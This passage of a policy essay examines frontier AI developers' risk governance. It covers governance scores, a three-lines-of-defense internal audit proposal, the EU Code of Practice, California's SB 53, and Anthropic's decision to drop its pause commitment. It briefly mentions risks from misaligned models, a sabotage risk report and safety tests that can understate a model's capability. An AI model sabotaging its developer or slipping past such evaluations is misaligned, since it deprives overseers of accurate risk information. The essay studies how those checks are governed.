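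The scores measure written commitments, and a company that writes little may do more than it promises. Microsoft got only 25% for risk governance overall, although its Office of Responsible AI reviews hundreds of sensitive cases a year. A company can also write an ambitious framework and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, as well as the subjectivity of scoring. One of them, Siméon Campos, is also the lead author of the scheme they used as a benchmark, so companies that organize their work differently unsurprisingly score badly.

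The most useful finding from Stelling and colleagues may be the gap between ordinary and best practice. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would get 75%, nearly four times the median, but one that did the same for risk analysis would get only 39%. They suggest that risk committees and auditors have a long history in other industries, while good methods for measuring some frontier AI risks don't exist yet. If so, these companies could improve their governance considerably by copying banks, but would still need AI researchers to work out what the committees should examine.

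The scores are also going out of date. Anthropic got only 25% for board-level risk oversight because it had no designated committee. It now has one, but it has also dropped its commitment to pause, so a new assessment could easily raise some of its scores and lower others.

### The argument for internal audit

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett argued for copying other industries in two 2023 papers, *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* and *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. Under his proposal, the researchers and product managers who create a model would be the first line of defense, a separate risk team the second, and internal auditors the third. The auditors would report to the board so that directors don't depend entirely on what executives choose to tell them.

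Schuett argues that this independence is especially valuable in frontier AI because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and a company can't easily undo a release. Auditors could find risk management practices that don't work, and they could give whistleblowers someone to approach. He accepts that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that an auditor who can't recognize a bad practice won't be much use.

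For example, suppose a safety team reports that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. An auditor who asks for the raw results might discover that the testers gave the model 20 minutes for each task, although a real attacker would have months. Only an auditor who knows how models are tested would see why that matters. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewers could confirm that the test took place on time without asking about the 20-minute limit. Even Anthropic's own specialists failed to anticipate the 2026 test incidents, so ordinary auditors probably would have failed too. Schuett's argument therefore best supports giving AI specialists an auditor's independence and access to the board.

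### What the EU Code and California's SB 53 require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to turning the three lines into a rule. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company meets the Code's requirement to define responsibilities if it assigns them roughly as follows:

- oversight goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body;
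- ownership of the risks goes to the executives who run research and product development;
- support and monitoring go to at least one senior executive who does not run those activities;
- assurance goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or an equivalent to support them.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. None of this requires a new body. A developer could use its existing audit committee and internal auditors, and make its chief risk officer responsible for monitoring. The Code rules out some double roles, however, and someone who runs research would not qualify for the monitoring role. Anthropic made its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. A company with such an arrangement would have to give the monitoring role to another executive. Meta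 declined to sign the Code in 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves companies more freedom. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the "internal governance practices" that ensure it is carried out and how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. Developers must also let employees report dangers anonymously. They can assign all this work to existing offices, a new AI body or both.

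Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law thus gives some force to whatever structure a company has promised to maintain. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification, and a vague promise is harder to violate than a precise one. For example, a developer that commits to "consider" a pause keeps that commitment even if it considers one only briefly.

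### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Anthropic removed this language from the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund give two reasons for the change. The main one is that the total risk depends on all frontier developers. If Anthropic paused while others continued, companies with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic believes it would lose its ability to do safety research. The other is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a dangerous threshold, because admitting that it had would require expensive safeguards or even a pause.

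By February, Anthropic faced this incentive in practice. Anthropic (2026) reports that two weeks before the change, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold at which a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher. But it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed explanation of how it had reduced the risks of misaligned models. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that the old rule had become inconvenient, although Anthropic did publish a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 that addressed some of the same issues.

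Anthropic had relaxed its rules before. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied a security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic could make each change without the consent of anyone outside its own governance structure, although the three-day delay was trivial and very few companies could stop a determined insider.

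Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the February change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. They doubted the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they acknowledge that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding. They also expect the change to increase the chance that a model with unacceptable risks is released, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

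Anthropic's old *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, was also less strict than its reputation. If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the policy required the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", but not necessarily to withdraw the model.

The new policy keeps the existing safeguards, and Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should. The policy also makes a narrower commitment: if Anthropic has a model that could largely automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise to pause therefore now applies only when Anthropic is well ahead and has the least to lose by waiting, and no longer covers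 a close race, when the pressure to release would be greatest.

This is fairly strong evidence that a dedicated structure doesn't bind the company that created it. Anthropic had the highest governance score of the 12 companies, a special officer, and a trust that elects most of its board, yet its best-known commitment lasted less than two and a half years. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which can't veto them. The argument about competitors is serious and may have persuaded the directors and trustees. Unless they publish their deliberations, outsiders can't tell whether the board agreed or gave in.

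The structure did make the change easier to see. Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. A legal duty could be harder to drop, but SB 53 may do little to hold Anthropic to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal obligations, so the state's fines for breaking a published framework may not apply to the policy's promises.
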